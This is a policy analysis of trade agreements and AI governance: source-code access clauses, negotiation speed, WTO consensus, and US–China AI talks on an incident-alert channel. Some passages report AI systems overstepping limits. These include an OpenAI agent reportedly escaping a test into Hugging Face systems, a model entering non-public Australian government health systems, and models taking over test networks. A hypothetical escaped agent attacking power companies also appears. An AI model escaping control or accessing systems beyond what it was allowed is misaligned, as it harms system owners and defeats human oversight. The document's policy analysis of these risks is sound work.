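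The same problem arises with criticism of the EU's agreement with India. In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) argues that the agreement's exceptions would let India examine an AI system only after an investigation had begun. This criticism has some credibility because Kushe otherwise supports using trade agreements for AI cooperation. But the published text, which lawyers may still revise, does not support it. The exception in *Digital Trade* (India's Department of Commerce, 2026) lets authorities demand source code "as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use" when they inspect software to enforce the law, which covers inspection before release. The text also names safe and trustworthy AI as a legitimate objective.

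Kushe is right that the agreement does not make companies keep logs of how their systems behave. It also does not give India's regulators new powers, which India would have to create in its own law, as the EU did with the AI Act. The agreement would then allow regulators to use those powers. The two sides also have to consider adding further provisions within five years.

The American clause deserves more of the criticism. Besides the problem with "specific", it allows a company to make its code available only "to the regulatory body". A regulator that relied on a private evaluation group might have to hire the group's experts or bring them in under its own authority. This could matter because private groups do much of the skilled work in AI testing. Jones and colleagues see a similar uncertainty in the UK's agreement with Ukraine, which allows access for "designated" certification bodies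 without defining them.

The critics' best evidence is that trade commitments can weaken a law before anyone files a complaint. Jones and colleagues report that the EU narrowed the AI Act to fit source-code clauses it had already signed. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, a 2023 Euractiv report, bases this on internal Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. The change restricted access to source code for public authorities and outside auditors. The EU still gave the Commission broad powers over frontier models, but a smaller country with fewer trade lawyers might have given up on such powers more readily.

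Political pressure can have the same effect without a panel. In connection with US trade talks, Canada announced in June 2025 that it would drop its digital services tax, and it completed the repeal in March 2026. The USMCA allows such taxes if they don't discriminate, and no panel had ruled against Canada's. If Canada began testing American models before release, the US could use the source-code clause to support a threat of tariffs, even if its legal case was weak.

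### Who wrote the rules?

Technology companies were closely involved in shaping digital trade rules from the start. Public Citizen, a US consumer group that opposes these rules, describes how lobbyists used personal relationships with officials to promote free data flows and a ban on government demands for source code. Public Citizen is not a neutral source, but the companies' interest in the source-code ban is undisputed, and their industry associations still openly defend it.

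The rules then spread from one negotiation to the next. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* describes those two agreements as the most detailed proposals in the WTO's e-commerce talks, which 86 members had joined by 2022. Canada, the EU, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and the US supported a source-code clause, while China and some developing countries opposed it. Negotiators met in private and some governments kept their proposals secret, so outsiders had to rely on a leaked draft.

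Industry also had better access to the negotiators. In the UK, according to Jones and colleagues, companies could give regular advice on digital trade through an official advisory group, which no longer exists. Universities, unions and consumer groups had nothing similar. In the US, official advisory committees comment on trade policy, and their members can see confidential texts. USTR must report the committees' views to Congress before each joint review of the USMCA.

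In October 2023 the US stopped supporting source-code clauses at the WTO, along with rules on data flows, the location of servers and non-discrimination. It said it needed room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. The US had promoted the strictest version of the source-code clause and had been its most powerful supporter. The reversal did not change the USMCA or the US agreement with Japan.

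New Zealand also stopped negotiating source-code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about algorithmic bias. The UK, the EU, Australia, Singapore and Japan kept using the clause but refined its exceptions. The criticism therefore had some effect, mostly outside the American agreements.

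The current US administration takes a different view from its predecessor and treats some foreign digital rules as trade barriers. The USMCA review gave industry a chance to defend the old text and ask for more. In November 2025, CCIA (2025) urged USTR to preserve the digital trade chapter. BSA, which represents software companies, asked USTR to reject any attempt to reopen or dilute the chapter. CTA, the consumer electronics association, also wanted to keep the ban on demands for source code.

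Public Citizen's survey of the submissions found two requests that matter for frontier AI. CCIA's proposal on weights would close the most useful gap in the current clause. The other request would stop governments from putting heavier duties on dominant platforms. Rules for frontier AI deliberately put heavier duties on a few developers, so depending on the clause's wording, companies could use it to challenge a computing threshold.

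Opponents have also used the review. Members of Congress (2025) asked USTR in November 2025 to eliminate or revise provisions that would limit their power to regulate large technology companies. On 22 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky sent a sharper letter (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They called for any revised agreement to drop the source-code clause and objected to the proposal on weights. They also asked whether officials had discussed source-code secrecy with technology executives, and whether the administration would promise not to sign agreements that override AI regulation.

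The letter overstates how much the present clause restricts American regulators. It says the clause stops the US from requiring companies to share source code except in open investigations, but doesn't mention that the ban covers only software owned in another member country. The ban would not normally apply to a federal or state law on testing American frontier models. The warning about weights is more important, because a new clause could keep Canada and Mexico from examining the most capable American models. But the harms Warren and Schakowsky describe are surveillance pricing, job losses, scams and chatbots that endanger children. They do not mention biological attacks or loss of control.

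By 18 October 2026 ICPA had found no government proposal on weights, and Article 19.16 was unchanged. The request remains a lobbying position.

### Could AI safety advocates use the same channels?

USTR is accepting comments on the USMCA from anyone until 12 January 2027, as well as requests to speak at a public hearing. Kilcrease and Gertz (2025), in *CNAS Public Comments on Economic Security and USMCA*, show how a group outside industry can use this process. They submitted model treaty text on economic security that negotiators can copy.

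An AI safety group could do the same for Article 19.16. The most useful change would be to replace its exception with something like "Nothing in this Article prevents a Party from requiring access to source code, training records or model weights, before or after release, to test a model for dangerous capabilities." A second sentence could extend this right to outside experts who work for the regulator and accept confidentiality rules. The earlier draft clause on testing would need such an exception in any agreement with an American-style source-code clause. Otherwise, the agreement might forbid governments to demand the access that the testing clause requires them to obtain.

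The exception should let regulators examine weights on the developer's own computers where possible, because every copy in a government office is another target for thieves. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so developers have good reason to guard them, and safety advocates should worry about extra copies as much as the companies do.

Getting the wording adopted would be much harder than submitting it. Public comments are the weakest form of access, and industry associations supplement them with committee seats, regular meetings and detailed complaints about particular foreign laws. Safety groups would also be asking a trade office to protect regulation, when its main job is to open foreign markets. Consumer groups and unions could be allies, but many of them want to delete the clause rather than improve its exceptions.

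Jones and colleagues propose a more promising approach for the UK, a permanent advisory group on digital trade that would include researchers, unions and consumer groups as well as companies, along with regulators and the country's AI Safety Institute. The institute's staff know from experience what access their tests require and where developers refuse it. They could check a draft clause before the government agreed to it, which would be far easier than persuading every other signatory to change it later.

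## Do trade talks move fast enough and include the right countries?

A well-drafted safety clause has no effect until governments agree on it, sign it and ratify it. For recent digital trade rules, that process has taken from 20 months to more than eight years. The US and China, where developers build most frontier AI, share only one major trade agreement, the WTO, where a single member can block a new rule. Smaller groups can move faster, but no existing one includes both countries.

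### From first talks to entry into force

| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | Signed or adopted | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA (Chile, New Zealand, Singapore) | May 2019 | January 2020 | June 2020 | January 2021, without Chile at first | 20 months |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | July 2023 | July 2024 | 7 May 2025 | 1 February 2026 | About 2½ years |
| UK accession to the CPTPP | June 2021 | March 2023 | July 2023 | December 2024 for the first members, September 2026 for the last | 3½ to 5 years |
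| WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce | January 2019 | 2024 | 28 March 2026, as an interim arrangement | Target of mid-2027 | About 8½ years |

The WTO agreement on electronic commerce sets basic rules for digital trade, such as accepting electronic signatures and customs forms. Its supporters asked the WTO's General Council to add it to the WTO rulebook in February and December 2025, but failed to get consensus both times. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) sets out how they now plan to apply it among themselves. The declaration lists 40 participants, including the EU. The official figure of 66 counts the EU's 27 member countries instead of the EU itself, and some sources say 67, probably because they count both.

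The agreement takes effect once governments deposit 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. Singapore's ambassador Tan Hung Seng, one of the coordinators, called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible target" for this, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Some participants are still at an early stage. Switzerland's public consultation on ratifying runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026) in *WTO*, a post on a Swiss international law blog.

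Much of the delay comes after negotiations end. The EU and Singapore took a year to agree on a text and another 18 months to bring it into force, according to the dates in The Online Citizen's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement establishing rules for cross-border digital trade* (2026). The UK signed its CPTPP accession in 2023, but the accession took effect with Mexico only in June 2026 and with Canada in September, according to Business Quarter's *UK secures full access to CPTPP* (2026).

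DEPA was quick to negotiate partly because the three countries that wrote it were small, open economies with similar views, and partly because many of its clauses require little. Its AI article did not require any of them to change a law. A binding duty to test frontier models would probably take longer, since most governments would first have to create a testing body and give it legal powers.

Trade negotiators can work much faster when they have a deadline. The EU and the UK began talks on their post-Brexit trade agreement in March 2020, finished on 24 December and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021, before the European Parliament had approved it. Governments could apply an AI safety clause provisionally too. But the EU and the UK started with nearly identical rules and faced new tariffs from 1 January if they failed. AI safety negotiators would have no common rules to start from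 and no deadline with similar consequences.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show how far AI can advance in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

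Those results are less than eight months apart, and even DEPA took more than twice as long. If governments had begun negotiating a safety clause in April and defined a dangerous cyber model as one that could take over a small, poorly defended network, they would have needed a new definition by December, probably while still negotiating.

Other ways of making binding rules are also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Summits produce declarations within months, but those are voluntary. The slowness therefore comes mostly from making binding law, and the faster trade agreements compare quite well with other ways of doing that.

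### What failed in Yaoundé

The WTO's trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The meeting ended without a ministerial declaration or a work plan for reforming the WTO. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026) quotes the chair, Cameroon's trade minister, as saying "we ran out of time".

The most visible failure was in Yaoundé, where WTO members did not renew their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. The moratorium had been in place since 1998 but needed repeated renewal, and it lapsed on 30 March.

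Accounts differ on who was to blame. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members had agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Chris Southworth of the International Chamber of Commerce's UK branch, quoted in GTR's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*, says that the US and India "torpedoed" a workable deal on the Saturday. The accounts may describe different moments, since USTR's covers the final hours, early on Monday. The US had wanted a permanent moratorium, while Brazil and India preferred a shorter extension that would leave them freer to collect tariffs later.

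Members were therefore arguing largely about how long to extend an existing rule that most of them supported. A new duty to test frontier models would be much harder to agree on. According to USTR, the impasse also held up a reform agenda that every member had endorsed. A safety clause negotiated as part of a larger package could likewise fail because of disputes unrelated to AI.

WTO members made no decisions on reform or the moratorium at a two-day General Council meeting in October 2026, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects the WTO to play only a limited role in future trade policy and has invited other governments to sign a separate agreement against digital tariffs.

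### How one member can stop a deal

The WTO normally decides by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. Silence counts as consent, but a single objection blocks the proposal, whether it comes from the US or from a country with a thousandth of US trade.

Adding a new agreement to the WTO rulebook requires the consent of every member, even when the agreement would bind only the governments that want it. Junio reports that 165 of the 166 members supported adding one on investment, but it remains outside the rulebook.

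The interim arrangement for e-commerce was meant to get around this problem, but it has also met objections. At the General Council in July 2026, India and Pakistan asked what authority the participants had to use the WTO's director-general and staff. Pakistan did not object to the agreement's content. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the US said the deal is "not a WTO agreement", while China and Singapore defended it.

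The WTO veto protects small countries from having larger ones impose rules on them, and it makes governments more likely to keep the rules they accept. Critics such as John Ferguson of Economist Enterprise call it "paralysis by design". For AI safety, outvoting the US or China would achieve little, because either could ignore a limit it had opposed. But the WTO also gives a veto to more than a hundred governments with no frontier developer to regulate, and some of them might use it to bargain over farm subsidies or fishing.

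The WTO's consensus rule is unlikely to change soon. Members have formally discussed reform since 2022 without narrowing their differences. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), keeping the rule is one of the few things they broadly agree on.

### Which agreements include the main AI powers

Most frontier AI comes from the US and China. The EU has the most detailed binding rules for frontier models, and the UK has one of the most experienced testing institutes.

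| Agreement | US | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce (not yet in force) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CPTPP | No | Applied | No | Yes |
| DEPA | No | Applied | No | No |
| RCEP | No | Yes | No | No |
| USMCA | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | No | No | Yes | No |

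The US and China have no free trade agreement with each other. Their "Phase One" deal of January 2020 covers matters such as farm purchases and intellectual property, but it has no independent panel to rule on disputes. If officials cannot settle a complaint, the complaining government decides how to respond. Negotiators who wanted an AI safety duty enforced by a panel would therefore have to get it through the WTO or write a new treaty. The two governments can also discuss AI in their trade talks, but an understanding reached there would not give either side a panel to complain to.

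China is trying to join two of the agreements in the table. It applied to the CPTPP in September 2021 and to DEPA that November. DEPA's members set up a working group on China's application in August 2022, chaired by Chile, according to *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee commences Accession Working Group for China* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2022). In May 2026 ministers were still discussing unresolved issues and told their negotiators to speed up, according to a report carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service. Smaller applicants have overtaken China. Costa Rica has joined, and DEPA's members reached a substantive conclusion on Peru's accession in January 2026, according to *Peru advances toward Digital Economy Partnership Agreement membership* (MLex, 2026).

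The CPTPP has not opened accession talks with China. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 its members agreed to open talks with those three countries. Every existing member has to approve a new one, so the UK now has a veto over China's entry. Even a close partner of most members can expect a long wait. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called joining "unavoidable" but expects no final deal before June 2030, according to Korea Pro's *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable* (2026).

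China's applications give existing members some leverage. The US got Mexico to reform its labour law while Mexico still wanted a trade deal. Similarly, before admitting China, DEPA's members could ask it to commit to testing frontier models. They would have to accept the same commitment, and so far they have agreed only to "endeavour" to promote safe AI. Even without a new clause, membership would let Singapore or Korea ask China in writing what it has done under DEPA's AI article.

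But neither agreement would include both China and the US. A Chinese promise to Chile or Japan might improve safety in China, but it would not reassure an American government that feared falling behind, because the US could not bring a case if China broke the promise.

China already has digital trade ties with its neighbours. An upgrade to its trade agreement with ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, includes the digital economy and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. ASEAN signed its own digital framework agreement on 14 November. Pitlo (2026), in *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*, expects the framework to help with digital identity, electronic invoices, customs and payments, which are all ordinary trade matters.

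### The USMCA's yearly reviews

The US is also uncertain about the USMCA, one of the most important agreements it does belong to. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026) confirms that on 1 July 2026 the US "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form". Mexico and Canada both wanted to extend it.

The agreement is still fully in force. Its 16-year term ends on 1 July 2036, and the July meeting was the three governments' first chance to add another 16 years. They must now hold a joint review every year until they agree to an extension or the agreement expires. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that they can extend it at any time if all three heads of government confirm this in writing.

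Yearly reviews would suit AI quite well in principle, because they would let governments regularly propose new clauses or update old ones. In practice, they also give the US a regular opportunity to demand concessions. The first two rounds of talks between the US and Mexico, in May and June, dealt with cars, steel, agriculture, labour, the environment and economic security. The digital chapter matters in the review mainly because of the dispute over source code. Canada or Mexico could propose a duty to test American models, but it would be asking for a favour while trying to protect its access to the American market.

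### Updating an agreement without renegotiating it

Supporters of using trade agreements reasonably answer the complaint about slow talks by arguing that governments need to negotiate the basic duty only once, and a committee can then update the details.

Some trade bodies can do a lot in one meeting. In November 2026 the CPTPP's ministers adopted a list of people to chair dispute panels, created a temporary support office in Japan and set up a platform for cooperation on economic coercion. But they could not change the e-commerce rules at that meeting and could only launch negotiations on them. Those rules largely date from the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks, which ended in 2015, 11 years before members started to update them. The new talks are an obvious place to propose an AI safety clause, and PECC's proposal on AI principles was written for the e-commerce chapter.

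The WTO's e-commerce agreement would be harder to adapt. None of its 38 articles is about AI. Under the closest provision, governments would "endeavour" to adopt measures that aim to ensure the safety of goods and, "where applicable", services. This is broader than the consumer protection article in the EU–Singapore agreement, which covers only goods, but less binding. The participants must review the agreement within two years of its entry into force and may raise new subjects then. If it enters into force on their target date, the review is due by mid-2029. An amendment would need consensus in the agreement's committee and acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and any change to the parties' obligations would bind only those that accepted it.

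An annex that a committee can amend by majority vote, like the one in the draft testing clause, would be quicker, but a yearly review might still be too slow. A committee that met in January 2026 and again in January 2027 would have missed both of the UK institute's results. The committee could instead meet every three months, or the treaty could refer to a list of dangerous capabilities that the international network of testing institutes keeps current. The WTO's food safety agreement is a model for the second option. It relies on standards from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a separate body that can revise them without WTO members having to amend the treaty.

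Governments might hesitate to let technical experts decide when a legal duty applies to their own companies. They could keep some control if each government had, say, 30 days to object to a change, and the new list applied only to those that didn't. The main duty will also stay current much longer if it is worded as "test every covered model before release" than if it specifies a number of computing operations.

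The drafters of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) divided it into modules by subject so that other governments could copy one without taking the rest. A group of governments could write a separate AI safety module and invite others to adopt it. This would spread the wording quickly, but a government that copied the text into its own law would have no obligations to the other governments using it.

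### Starting with a small group

A small group of governments could act without waiting for the US and China. The participants in the WTO's e-commerce agreement account for about 70% of world trade. The EU and the CPTPP's members, who include the UK, Japan, Canada and Australia, already hold a joint trade dialogue and met during the Yaoundé conference, according to the *2026 CPTPP-EU Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026). If these governments agreed to test frontier models before release, American and Chinese developers would have to comply to sell there, even though their own governments had not signed the agreement.

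The strongest argument for starting without the two leading AI powers is that most developers want customers in Europe and Japan, and one shared test would cost them less than a dozen different ones. Later members could also use the experience that the first members gain with evaluations and incident alerts.

The method works only for models that companies want to sell in those markets. A developer could release a model at home first, or use it internally, and the group would have no say. The group also could not verify a training run in Nevada or Guizhou or enforce a halt there. The US might also respond with tariffs, as its pressure on Canada over the digital services tax suggests.

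The e-commerce agreement has two other weaknesses as a template. A government can withdraw on 60 days' notice, which would let it leave shortly before a risky AI release. And when a government joins, it or any existing party can refuse to apply the agreement between the two of them. This clause would let rivals opt out of checking on each other's AI, even though they have the most reason to do so. The agreement is a good model for handling disputes. It sends appeals to arbitration while the WTO's Appellate Body is not functioning, so a losing government cannot block a ruling by appealing to a body that is unable to hear the case.

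### What the European Parliament and the WTO have in mind

The European Parliament's resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, calls for a WTO working group on AI and for "a global minimum floor of protections against the most serious risks". It does not define those risks, but the phrase could easily include catastrophic ones.

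The Parliament asks the European Commission to pursue that floor through the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's ethics framework, rather than have the WTO negotiate it. The WTO group would let members exchange knowledge and cooperate on AI policy. Even a resolution about trade policy sends the gravest risks to other forums, although the three it names have no means of enforcement.

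The Parliament wants to pursue higher standards through a coalition of like-minded partners that can move faster, settle disagreements between regulators and adapt its commitments as the technology changes. It also wants every future EU digital trade agreement to include cooperation on AI regulation and to preserve the technical access that regulators need. The requests for future agreements are the most practical, because the Commission regularly negotiates such agreements. But the resolution is not binding, so the Commission can decline to follow it.

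The WTO's work on AI is mainly about economics. *Trading with intelligence* (2025), a report by WTO staff, examines how AI could lower trade costs, how poorer countries could avoid being left behind, and how conflicting national rules could hold back trade. In its simulations, AI adds almost 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040 if every region adopts it, and just under 7 if adoption is uneven. The report acknowledges ethical and societal risks, but none of its chapter or section headings concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control. It does not represent the views of WTO members, who are "slowly" bringing AI onto the agendas of WTO bodies, according to the director-general's foreword.

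A working group could broaden that agenda. For example, the UK and the EU could explain their frontier model tests to governments that have none, with American and Chinese officials present. The WTO's existing committees on product rules and services could host this discussion now, but a new group would need the consent of all 166 members, including those that objected to the e-commerce arrangement even when they did not disagree with its content.

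## What has happened when AI safety was discussed in trade talks?

Trade agreements are law, but officials can also use trade talks to discuss AI safety without making any law. Trade ministers have standing teams, regular meetings and access to their leaders. Governments have used trade talks for AI since 2021, in an EU–US council, a US–UK technology deal and the US–China talks of 2026. None produced a binding commitment, so no government could bring a dispute over them. Such talks are worth having only if officials get useful safety work done and can keep it going when the two sides are in conflict over trade.

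### The EU–US Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the US launched the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, after the tariff disputes of Donald Trump's first term. Its ministers met about twice a year but did not negotiate a trade agreement. Between meetings, ten working groups dealt with subjects such as technical standards, supply chains and export controls.

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the council adopted a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. The two sides planned to agree on a common vocabulary, work together on standards and testing tools, and monitor AI risks, partly by keeping a shared tracker of existing and emerging ones.

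The two sides published the vocabulary first, as a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023, and expanded it a year later. Shared definitions matter because governments cannot compare test results if they mean different things by "robustness" or "risk". The monitoring work produced less, and no public tracker seems to have followed. Ministers also proposed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers at the May 2023 meeting, and the G7 adopted such a code that October. This reversed Meltzer's division of labour, since a trade forum helped to start the work and the G7 finished it.

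The council came closest to addressing frontier AI safety at its sixth meeting, in Belgium in April 2024, when the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute agreed to start a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and technical trends. That was the ministers' last meeting. Nobody formally abolished the council, but it stopped meeting after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Trade and foreign policy disputes disrupted the EU-US Trade and Technology Council from the start. A quarrel over a submarine contract that France lost to the US and the UK almost delayed the first meeting. In December 2022, European anger about American subsidies for electric cars dominated the agenda and EU commissioner Thierry Breton stayed away, but the ministers still adopted the AI roadmap. The council's AI work continued through these disputes but ended after a change of government. A new administration could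 drop the council by not scheduling another meeting, whereas a government that wants to leave a trade agreement usually has to give formal notice and wait.

### The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal

The US and the UK signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Under its AI section, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would work as partners to develop good practice in measuring AI models, study the most advanced capabilities and exchange staff.

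The memorandum was to take effect alongside substantial progress on a separate tariff deal, which the two governments had outlined in May 2025. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the US had suspended the memorandum because it was dissatisfied with that progress. American complaints included the UK's digital services tax and its food safety rules. Neither concerns AI testing, but the dispute put the partnership between the two testing bodies on hold along with the rest of the memorandum.

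Governments commonly link subjects in trade talks because they get more by threatening to withhold something the other side wants. But withholding cooperation on AI testing is a poor threat, since the US also benefits when British testers find a dangerous capability in an American model.

The suspension probably did less harm than it could have, because the two institutes had worked together before the deal. They signed their own memorandum in April 2024 and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. After the suspension, the UK institute also kept its access to American models, which depends on the companies rather than on a trade deal. In 2026 it tested OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which would have been very difficult without OpenAI's help. Governments that want to include AI testing in a trade package would do well to give the testers a separate agreement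 first, so that testing can continue if the package fails.

### How AI entered the US–China trade talks

The US and China had held official AI talks before 2026. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) calls the declaration their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security.

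AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A week earlier, according to a Fudan University analysis, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also leads the trade talks, leading the American side. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed after the summit that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. They gave no date or agenda.

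The same summit produced two new bodies for economic disputes, a trade council (which the US calls the Board of Trade) and an investment council. Xu, Ji and Wu (2026) report in the South China Morning Post article *China and US agree to establish trade and investment councils* that the governments also agreed in principle to match each other's tariff cuts. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' official accounts of the summit and concludes that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

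The first AI session took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent suggested the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty.

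Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva, but this was the first run by trade officials. The ministry also said that Vice Premier He and Bessent had led the AI session themselves, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

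Bessent wanted the US and China to agree on the main AI risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI in cyberspace, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. These topics are much closer to catastrophic risk than the AI clauses in trade agreements, which deal mostly with ethics and commerce. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, urged officials to talk seriously about losing control of frontier models. A commentary from Tsinghua University complained that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the US to propose many of the topics.

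Greer said in September that the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, although China has consistently wanted to reopen that subject. He had also said during the May summit that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to another Fudan University analysis. Leaving chip controls out made the AI session easier to hold, because the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling their most bitter technology dispute.

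### The incident-alert channel

Xi and Trump agreed to create the alert channel at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording, which differs. The White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council described an AI Dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

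"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but that the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference could affect whether an official sends an alert, because "AI incidents" could include a self-driving car crash, while "super intelligence incidents" might cover only the most capable models. The EU and the US began their AI cooperation by agreeing on definitions, but the US and China have not yet published a shared name for the subject.

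Neither government has published a threshold for alerts, and Bessent's descriptions of them have changed. In September the alerts concerned events that affect national security, but by November either government would be able to warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

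Whether the US would have to report an incident could depend on the wording. For example, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The US would probably have to report this under the November description, because the incident was serious and involved an American model. Under the September description, it could argue that an attack on a private company was not a national security event. In a separate incident in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Even if the US alerted China to such an incident, the channel would not include Australia, where it happened.

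EconoTimes also points out that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a country could mistake a technical fault for an attack if the two governments share no criteria for alerts and no understanding of how to respond.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts breaking into American power companies. China notices and tells the US that it was an accident. The alert could prevent a military response, but only if the US believes it. A government that had launched the attack on purpose might send the same message, so the US would need something it could check, such as the agent's network addresses, the time it escaped and instructions for blocking it. If the attacks stopped once American engineers followed those instructions, China's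 explanation would be more credible. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what information to send, and the people who receive it would have to understand it.

The channel also has no penalty for failing to report. Neither government has publicly described a duty to do so, so China would break no rule by keeping the escape secret, nor would the US if the roles were reversed. A government that is embarrassed by an accident or wants to protect a secret model has good reasons to say nothing.

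Past experience with crisis lines between the US and China is discouraging, and an older article on China-US Focus calls an AI incident hotline of "questionable value" for this reason. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, for example, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary. A line between officials who meet regularly about trade may work better, because they know each other and have other business to protect. In Washington the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They could connect those communications to the AI channel, since an alert about a cyberattack would soon reach the military anyway.

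### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not mention such work.

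The main AI result Bessent announced after the meeting was about weapons. In a television interview reported by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two descriptions differ, because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision without necessarily starting a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop anyone from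 building or releasing a dangerous model.

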